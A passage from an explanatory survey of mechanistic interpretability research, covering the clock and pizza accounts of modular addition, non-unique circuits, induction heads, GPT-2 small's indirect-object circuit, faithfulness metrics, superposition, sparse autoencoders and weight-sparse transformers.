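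The midpoint may fall on either side of the centre. For 12 and 2 it is on the side of the 1, and for 9 and 5 it is on the side of the 7. To treat both sides alike, the model needs absolute values, which it can easily compute using pairs of neurons that set negative numbers to zero, with one neuron for the positive case and one for the negative. The midpoint also lies at half the angle of the sum, so the model doubles the angle with the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*.

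The two procedures give a candidate answer *c* different scores on each circle:

*clock: cos(w(a + b − c))*

*pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))*

The extra factor in the pizza's score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so a pizza circle cannot tell the two pairs apart, even though their sums are 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite.

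Researchers can use this weakness to tell the procedures apart, since the correct answer's score should depend on *a* − *b* in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this with what they called distance irrelevance, which is near 0 if the difference between the numbers explains the variation in the correct answers' scores. It was 0.17 for the altered model and 0.85 for the standard one.

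The other measure compares how the scores respond to small changes in each input vector. In a pizza network, the scores depend only on the sum of the vectors, so a small change to the first number's vector has the same effect as an identical change to the second's. A clock network multiplies the vectors together, so the effects usually differ. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the altered model reached 99.37% and the standard one 33.36%.

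The researchers also removed all but a few of the circles from the token vectors. With one circle left, the altered model got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular differences between the two numbers, as the pizza account predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because each circle covered some of the differences at which the others failed. The standard model needed only three circles to get every sum right. Predicting which sums will go wrong is more specific than predicting that the loss will rise.

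When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two designs, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Many networks used neither procedure in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for token vectors arranged in a circle, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. In some of the others, the vectors lay along a line or a more complicated curve. The team left those networks for later analysis, so their paper does not cover all the ways a transformer can add.

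### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the clock and the pizza are not different algorithms but versions of one general method, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, one can find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

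A prime modulus such as 113 does not split into smaller factors like 7 and 13, but McCracken and colleagues showed that each frequency can still narrow the answer down to a set of numbers that lie near one another on its circle. In the example above, frequency 14 leaves 17 and 25 as candidates, and frequency 35 eliminates 25. They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and found about that many in clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs.

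The rival accounts agree at this level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare this to two programmers writing the same search procedure with different data structures. The two programs are still different, so someone who wants to predict the effect of changing the attention weights needs the more detailed description.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and denied that the detailed descriptions differ as Zhong and colleagues had said. They grouped the neurons in the two example networks published by Zhong's team by frequency and examined the input to each group. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc. Vector addition, as in the pizza, produces a disc, whereas in a clock the points would lie on the edge of a circle. They concluded that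 the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

The disagreement is about where in the network the multiplication takes place. If attention performs it, the neurons should receive the finished sum of the angles, but if they receive only a disc, their own non-linear step has to perform the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues took a less firm position on this in their earlier analysis than the later debate suggests. They found that two of the four heads multiply, and only at one frequency each, while the other two mainly make the token vectors larger. The products for the remaining three frequencies must come from the neurons.

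Both sides accept that the network represents its inputs as sines and cosines and that its scores behave roughly like cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), and the ablations support this. How the network gets from one to the other is less settled. Zhong's measures describe the network's scores, while the discs describe the input to its neurons. A full account would have to explain how two networks with such similar discs can have such different values for distance irrelevance.

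Periodic features also appear in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to do modular addition with pictures instead of tokens. The generator also showed grokking, and it combined periodic features according to the trigonometric formulas.

### Exhaustive search in tiny networks

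The researchers who compared the clock with the pizza could test only the procedures they had thought of. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by choosing networks small enough for a computer to try every circuit. They wanted to know whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation.

The first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

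Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by testing every possible subset of the network's parts with the rest deleted. They found 85 subsets that still computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

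Next they started from the algorithm, taking two candidate procedures for XOR and searching for places in the network that could hold each procedure's intermediate results. They tested each placement with a form of activation patching, checking whether the output changed as expected under that procedure. They found 159 placements that passed every time, including some for each procedure.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit reading. The counts fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because less of each network was free to vary. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working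 circuits.

These totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because an exhaustive search counts two circuits separately even if they differ only by one connection that has no effect. The circuit test is also fairly lenient, because it checks that a circuit is sufficient but not that the network needs it. Nanda and colleagues tested both sufficiency and necessity, and also matched the size of the scores, so one cannot assume that thousands of rival accounts would pass their tests on modular addition. The placements are harder to dismiss, because they passed a causal test without a single error and that still wasn't enough to decide between two different procedures.

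### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their own result. One is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, an engineer may use whichever explanation is more convenient.

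That reply holds only for the predictions someone has checked. The clock and pizza accounts predict the same answers when the network is intact, but different results when all but one circle is removed. A safety team that relied on the wrong account would not notice the error until it intervened on the network or further training changed the part on which the accounts differ.

Researchers who want a single explanation can add requirements. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, with a causal reason for ignoring any it leaves out. They also acknowledge that finding a unique explanation may not be possible.

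Their networks were tiny, and they said that the problem might not carry over to large language models. Later papers looked for it there, with mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts but the same function in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so there may be a single procedure even though its location is ambiguous. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found using different but equally defensible choices of method, and showed that they were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

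## Induction heads and the indirect-object circuit in language models

The modular addition networks perform a single task, so nearly everything inside them relates to the algorithm. A language model uses the same attention heads and neurons for many kinds of text, so researchers studying one behaviour first have to find the parts that produce it. Of the two best-known circuits in language models, one continues a repeated sequence and the other chooses between two names. The circuit for names includes the heads that continue sequences.

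### How two heads continue a pattern

An induction head completes a pattern from earlier in the text. If token A was followed by token B and A appears again, the head raises the score of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in small transformers without MLP layers, where they could work out the mechanism from the weights.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, and for simplicity that each word is one token. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At "Dursley", it adds information about "Mrs" to the residual stream, which already represents "Dursley".

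The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "Mrs", its query encodes the current word. At each earlier position, its key reads the part of the residual stream to which the previous-token head wrote, so the key encodes the preceding word. The score for attending from position *i* to position *j* is then roughly

*score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁*

where *tᵢ* is the vector of the token at position *i*, and *W* is a matrix that combines the weights of both heads and gives high scores to matching tokens. The word before "Dursley" is "Mrs", so the key at "Dursley" matches the query. The induction head attends to "Dursley", and its value and output matrices copy that word and raise its score as the next token.

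This is composition within a circuit, because the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output. It requires at least two layers, since a key in the first layer can depend only on the token at its own position. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. The procedure works even for random tokens that never appeared together in the training data, so the model is not relying on memorised word pairs.

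Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same heads in larger models, whose weights were too hard to interpret. They therefore defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and raise that token's score.

This definition doesn't specify how the head does this. In GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, the team saw signs of another mechanism, in which an earlier head attends to the previous "Mrs" and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one to attend to "Dursley". The induction head uses the earlier head's output in its query instead of its key. Both mechanisms predict "Dursley", so researchers can tell them apart only by examining or changing the queries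 and keys.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models usually predict words late in a text better than words near the start, because they have more text to draw on. Olsson and colleagues called this improvement in-context learning, although many researchers use the term for learning a task from examples in a prompt. They measured it by comparing a model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They hypothesized that induction heads account for most of the difference.

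The team followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. At a difference of 0.4, the correct token typically gets about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period.

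The models' predictions also changed as one would expect. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at predicting phrases that had appeared before. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and an induction head would raise the score of "Dursley".

But induction heads could form at the same time as in-context learning improves without causing the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might be learning at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve prediction. For the large models they had only about 15 snapshots from training, so the match in timing is weaker evidence there. The timing also depends on how the model is trained. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025)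 found that longer contexts make these heads form later.

To test whether induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, the team changed the transformer so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token. This change makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier than before.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports more than 50,000 ablations of individual attention heads. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing these heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but the paper describes the evidence that they were the main cause there as only suggestive. Some of the in-context learning in those models could come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, which ablating single heads does not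 measure well.

The team ran no ablations on their full-scale models, relying instead on the timing and on examples from a 13-billion-parameter model. One head in that model copied repeated random tokens, but also attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another responded to lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads make it plausible that induction extends from exact tokens to meanings, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence on that point as medium in strength and correlational.

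*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later causal test on somewhat larger models. When researchers ablated all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that induction heads are necessary for that task, but models may depend on them less in ordinary text, which contains many other clues to the next word.

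### The sentence about Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a more complicated behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The task, introduced in the opening section, is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It is called indirect object identification because Mary is the sentence's indirect object. The team generated examples from 15 sentence templates, filled with common first names, places and objects.

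Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time. The scores differed by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because other words could also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, so measured performance depends on the sentences and on what counts as a correct answer.

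To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a form of activation patching called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along a chosen connection, such as the one from that head to the final scores. The other heads kept their original outputs. This measures the head's direct effect on one part of the model, whereas ordinary patching also includes effects that pass through other heads.

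They found 26 heads in seven classes, although the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the number as 28.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | Where they mainly attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" |
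| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies |

The model has to detect that "John" occurs twice, and it does this in two ways. The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads work less directly, through the mechanism described above. The previous-token heads have recorded at "went" that the word before it was "John", so the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". On repeated text, an induction head would then raise the score of "went". Here, later heads use its output to identify the name as a repeat and to locate where it first appeared.

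At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and copy information from it to the current position. This information enters the name movers' queries, making them attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy her name to the output. In tests with other names, the name movers placed the name they were given among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

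The negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads limit the model's confidence, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The circuit uses all three forms of composition that Elhage and colleagues distinguished. The previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads, the induction and duplicate-token heads affect the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads affect the queries of the name movers. The team also looked for the second induction mechanism, which works through queries, and found that it had no significant effect on this task.

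### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

The information that keeps the name movers from attending to "John" could identify either the name or its position. If it identifies the name, they would attend less to "John" wherever it appears. If it identifies the position, they would attend less to the place where the first "John" appears, whatever name is there. Both would produce "Mary", so correct answers alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

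Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the repeated name's identity and its position by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. In one, they swapped the first two names to get "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, but it first appears where Mary does in the original sentence. After this replacement, the average logit gap between the correct and repeated names fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John".

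Replacing the names with random ones while keeping the pattern of repetition left the pointer correct but made the name wrong, and the gap fell only to 2.45. Reversing both pieces of information brought the gap to −3.16, almost as strong a preference for the wrong name as the model normally has for the right one.

In these experiments, the account correctly predicts which wrong answer the model will give, which meets a demanding condition for saying that the model uses an identifiable algorithm. The experiments also show that the model relies more on the position where the repeated name first appeared than on the name itself, though "strike out the repeated name" is still a fair summary.

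Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design misleading sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the correct name should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces the two names and the part where John gives something away. The model then preferred "John", the wrong name, 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% in the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The team acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and they did not fully understand how the model processes them.

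### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, the team ablated every attention head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps information about grammar and removes information about who is who. The team did not set these heads to zero because later parts of the model may rely on their usual output.

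They then tested the circuit against three criteria. One of these, faithfulness, compares the gap between the two names in the isolated circuit with the gap in the full model. The full model's gap was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Removing the four S-inhibition heads from the circuit reduced its gap to 0.24, which left it almost unable to choose between the names, as expected if those heads pass on the information about repetition.

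Completeness tests whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. A model might contain two separate circuits, either of which could do the task. Researchers who had found only one of them would get a perfect faithfulness score. To detect such omissions, one removes a set of heads *K* from both the circuit *C* and the full model *M* and compares the results:

*incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|*

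Here *F* is the average gap between the names. If the circuit is complete, the score should be small for every choice of *K*. There are too many sets to test them all, so the team sampled some. The scores were small when they chose heads at random or removed a whole class at once. But a search that built up sets to make the score as large as possible reached scores of up to 3.09, about as large as the original gap. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

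Minimality tests whether every head is necessary. A head passes if removing it makes a clear difference, possibly after removing other heads that do the same job. Removing each of the 26 heads in this way changed the result by at least 1% of the model's original gap, though for some heads the change was only slightly larger than that.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. The team tested a 13-head version without the negative and backup name movers and a few weaker heads. Its gap differed from the full model's by only 0.1, making it more faithful than the larger circuit, but it failed the completeness test on random sets. Omitting heads can improve the score because some heads work against the right answer. Removing only the two negative name movers from the larger circuit raised the gap to 4.07, above that of the full model. A circuit that lacks both helpful and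 harmful heads may therefore match the full model because the errors cancel.

The 26 heads also depend on the MLP layers, which the team left in place. Removing any one of these layers after the first did little damage, but removing all of them gave a gap of −1.1, meaning the model preferred "John". The published circuit explains how the model moves information between words but doesn't explain what the MLP layers do to that information.

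Nanda wrote in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* that the indirect-object circuit was "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

### Backup heads

The name movers copy the answer to the output, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before now copied the name, and one of the negative name movers began to raise the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's.

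The team selected the eight heads with the largest effect after the removal, excluding those already in another class, and called them backup name movers. Four of them resemble ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to one of the mentions of "John". The category is therefore based on the heads' effect after the removal rather than on a shared mechanism.

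Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They did not test this or find out how the remaining heads change their behaviour when the name movers are missing.

The backup heads are an example of the spare capacity that can make ablation misleading. Path patching shows that the name movers contribute most to the answer in the intact model, so the drop of only 5% understates their importance. Someone trying to remove a behaviour from a model could likewise disable the heads responsible for it and find that the behaviour remains.

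### How the choice of ablation affects the score

The circuit's score of 87% depends on what the team put in place of the missing heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven papers that tested parts of language models by intervention and found that no two used the same method. The papers differed in the size of the parts they tested, the replacement values and the token positions they intervened at. Some damaged a normal run, while others started from an altered input and restored the original activations. Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit and others, and found that apparently minor differences in method often changed the scores considerably.

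The replacement value matters because it determines how much of the task the circuit has to perform. Wang's team averaged over sentences with three different names. In the original sentences one name always occurs twice, so an average over those would have carried the information that a name was repeated. A circuit that could not detect repetition could then have received that information from the replacement value.

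The faithfulness test also does not check the connections that the published circuit specifies between heads, because it removes only whole heads. It leaves all the connections among the remaining heads in place, including any that the explanation omits. For example, the test would not reveal whether the previous-token heads also influenced the name movers directly. Researchers can test the published circuit more strictly by ablating every connection outside it.

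Information can also spread through connections outside the circuit if researchers start from an altered sentence and restore the original activations inside the circuit. Starting from the original sentence and corrupting everything outside the circuit keeps the information within it.

Miller and colleagues concluded that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, and that changing the ablation in effect changes the circuit's task. They recommended stating more clearly exactly what a circuit is supposed to do. Two circuits tested in the same way can be compared, but a score of 87% in one paper and 80% in another does not show that the first circuit is better.

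### Circuits that change with the examples

Wang's team found their circuit by hand, but researchers now often use automated methods. A common one is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates how much corrupting each connection would change the model's loss and keeps the connections with the largest effects. These estimates are averages over a set of example prompts, so a different set may produce a different circuit.

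*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues that treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation, like estimating an average from a sample. The circuits found by this automated method changed markedly when the prompts were paraphrased. This problem is separate from the tiny XOR networks having several working circuits, because here the method finds different circuits for what should be the same task.

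Anani and colleagues proposed a remedy that deletes examples at random from the set, runs an existing discovery method on what remains, and repeats this many times. A component goes into the certified circuit if the share of runs that include it exceeds a threshold *τ*, and stays out if the share that exclude it exceeds *τ*. Otherwise, the procedure makes no decision about it.

They proved that, with high confidence, each certified decision stays the same after any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions in the original set of examples, where

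*r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋*

and *p* is the probability of deleting each example in a run. With *τ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.9, *r* is 5. But with *p* = 0.5 it is 0, so the procedure guarantees nothing. A useful guarantee therefore requires deleting most of the examples in each run, which means starting with a large set.

On tasks in GPT-2 small, including the indirect-object task, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than uncertified ones and were at least as accurate. In image classifiers, certification removed misleading components, such as a neuron associated with birds in a circuit for recognising crocodiles. This suggests that some of the instability comes from components that happen to suit a few examples but play no real part in the behaviour.

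The guarantee is narrower than "certified" may suggest. It does not cover paraphrasing a whole set of prompts, which replaces every example and so goes far beyond five changes. Certification also does not show that the components' functions have been described correctly, and a discovery method with a consistent bias could produce the same wrong circuit every time. It addresses sensitivity to the examples, but not the problem of choosing an ablation.

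### Recurrence across sizes and training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that most circuit research examines a single model, often at a single point in training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically do not know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium, in a copy trained from different random starting weights, or at earlier stages of training. In a preliminary check of GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues had found that a small number of heads directly affected the answer there too, but not all of them attended to the names, so the larger model may use a more complicated method.

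The best evidence for recurrence comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits for four simple tasks, including identifying indirect objects, in Pythia, a family of language models with saved versions from throughout training. The models they studied had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each stage of training, they used the automated method described above to find the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

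Similar kinds of heads appeared at similar points in training across models of different sizes. Induction heads usually formed soon after 2 billion tokens, which agrees with Olsson's results. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while the models were learning the indirect-object task or just before. As training continued to 300 billion tokens, some heads lost their roles and others took them over, occasionally quite late, but the overall procedure for the task stayed the same. Larger models used more components, but their circuits tended to be more stable.

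These findings are consistent with the instability found in other studies if the procedure is more stable than the set of parts that carry it out. An explanation based on roles, such as detecting the repeated name and then steering attention away from it, may hold for many models, but the heads that perform those roles may change when the same model is trained further.

Even the roles of heads can differ between models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found heads of the same type in Pythia, but those heads help the model answer correctly because they lower the score of the name that occurs most often, which is the wrong one. Disabling these heads would therefore improve GPT-2 small's answers and worsen Pythia's.

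The comparison covers one family of models and four simple tasks, and it follows the original training, not fine-tuning. It also doesn't address the effect of random starting weights. Olsson and colleagues also trained each of their models only once, so their evidence that induction heads recur comes from models of different sizes and designs rather than repeated runs of the same model.

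## The cat-and-car neuron and the dispute over a circuit's parts

Wang's team explained how GPT-2 small moves names between words, but did not break its MLP layers into parts. To explain what happens inside those layers, researchers need smaller parts, and neurons are the obvious candidates. The curve detectors showed how much researchers can learn from neurons that each detect one feature. Deeper in InceptionV1, however, researchers found a neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An early description, quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, also includes cat legs. The neuron became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things.

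Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. A positive weight from a line detector to a curve detector means that a line in that place is evidence for a curve. But if the cat-and-car neuron has a positive weight to a sports-car neuron, the same reasoning would make a cat's face evidence for a sports car. The network must have some way of preventing that mistake, and researchers can't interpret the weight until they find it. If two connected neurons have three meanings each, the weight between them has nine possible readings.

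Such neurons seemed to be common. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary of work from 2023, mentions a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network's features share its neurons. In September 2022 the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, published *Toy Models of Superposition*. The paper traced exactly how polysemantic neurons arise in tiny networks built for the purpose.

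Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five features. In the version below, the neurons can have negative outputs, and the five features' directions are spaced evenly around a circle.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| bridge | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| dice | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later neuron can check for a feature by using that feature's coefficients as its weights. When only a dog is present, the outputs are 1 and 0. The reading for "dog" is then 1, for "apple" and "dice" 0.31, and for "heart" and "bridge" −0.81. If later neurons ignore readings below 0.4, they detect only the dog. But someone looking only at neuron 1 will see it fire for dogs, apples and dice.

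The arrangement fails when certain features occur together. A dog and a heart together give outputs of 0.19 and 0.59, the same as an apple at 0.62 of its usual strength, so the later neurons detect an apple and miss the dog and the heart. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about one input in a thousand, so the network gains three extra features and makes only rare mistakes.

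Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. A network with two features and two neurons could give one feature the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons, because, as the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a layer that represents more features than it has neurons must contain some neurons that correspond to more than one feature.

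### Recovering features with a second network

If features share neurons, a researcher who wants to read circuits has to separate them first. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton used to find the missing curve detectors. If *x̂* is its approximation of the activations *x*, and *fᵢ(x)*, which is never negative, is the strength of feature *i*, training minimises

*‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)*

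The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when *x̂* is close to *x*. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researcher chooses *λ*, which determines how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for a shorter description.

In the example, an apple produces outputs of 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder could reproduce them perfectly with one feature for each neuron, for a total strength of 1.26. It could also use a single feature in the "apple" direction, for a total of 1, so the penalty is lower. The penalty cannot help the autoencoder recover the dog and the heart, since their outputs are identical to those of a weak apple.

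Anthropic applied the method in 2023 to a small language model and in May 2024 to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized version of its commercial model. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports that the team identified millions of features in a single layer. Lee's *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (2024) lists examples ranging from immunology and coding errors to deception and biological weapons.

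One feature corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team added its direction to the model's internal vector for every word, Claude brought up the bridge whatever the user asked. Anthropic let the public try this version for a day. The experiment shows that the direction can cause talk about the bridge, which a list of texts that activate the feature could not show. But a catalogue of features only lists parts, and Exame notes that Anthropic itself acknowledged that mapping what the model represents was not enough to explain everything it computes and did not by itself make the model safer.

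### What went wrong with the dictionaries

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so a researcher who builds a circuit from its features also has to deal with the leftover error, which may matter to the behaviour but has no interpretation.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary may split a feature for dogs into features for several breeds, and the training objective doesn't determine which size is right. The penalty causes a related problem called absorption. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for words that begin with S and another for "snake". The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by building the initial letter into the "snake" direction and switching off the general feature for that word. The general feature then appears to detect an initial S but has exceptions that are hard to predict from its label.

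Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that different teams mapping the same model reported different features, and that a feature with a clear label such as "God" might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text or to text with no visible connection to the label. If two feature dictionaries describe the same activations about equally well, researchers need another reason to believe that the network uses one of them.

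In a control experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. On common aggregate measures, these autoencoders scored similarly to those trained on the activations of trained models. This may be because the text itself contains features in superposition, which a random network largely passes on. Some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a good average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has captured them.

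Work on the method continued anyway, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a new variant that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. But simpler methods did as well or better on several practical tasks. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a satirical verse about the field, explains one of the verse's jokes as a complaint that training sparse autoencoders is more art than science.

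### Training with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, describes transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero. The team started with an ordinary dense network. During training, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, set the rest to zero, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights remain. Each neuron receives input from only a few others, which leaves far fewer connections to explain.

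At the same task performance, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Making the network larger while keeping it sparse improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size. But Barez and colleagues report that such networks remain hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a short description can state what a single weight does across the whole training distribution, not only within one task. An automated procedure found descriptions that held up on new text for up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights with a high impact on the model's loss, compared with 0–3% in dense models. Sparse training therefore helps a great deal, but even in the best case the procedure failed to explain most of the high-impact weights.

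Gao's team had to train the sparse models from scratch, called them "extremely inefficient to train and deploy", and thought they were unlikely ever to match the best models. They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one so that the sparse model could serve as a readable stand-in. This approach shares a difficulty with sparse autoencoders, because it explains a second network and someone has to show that the explanation holds for the first.

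### Two hundred neurons for a verb

In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that part of the case against neurons rested on a poor comparison. Earlier studies had compared autoencoder features with the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. But each entry mixes the outputs of all the neurons in the layer, so there is little reason to expect it to mean anything by itself. The layer's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons.

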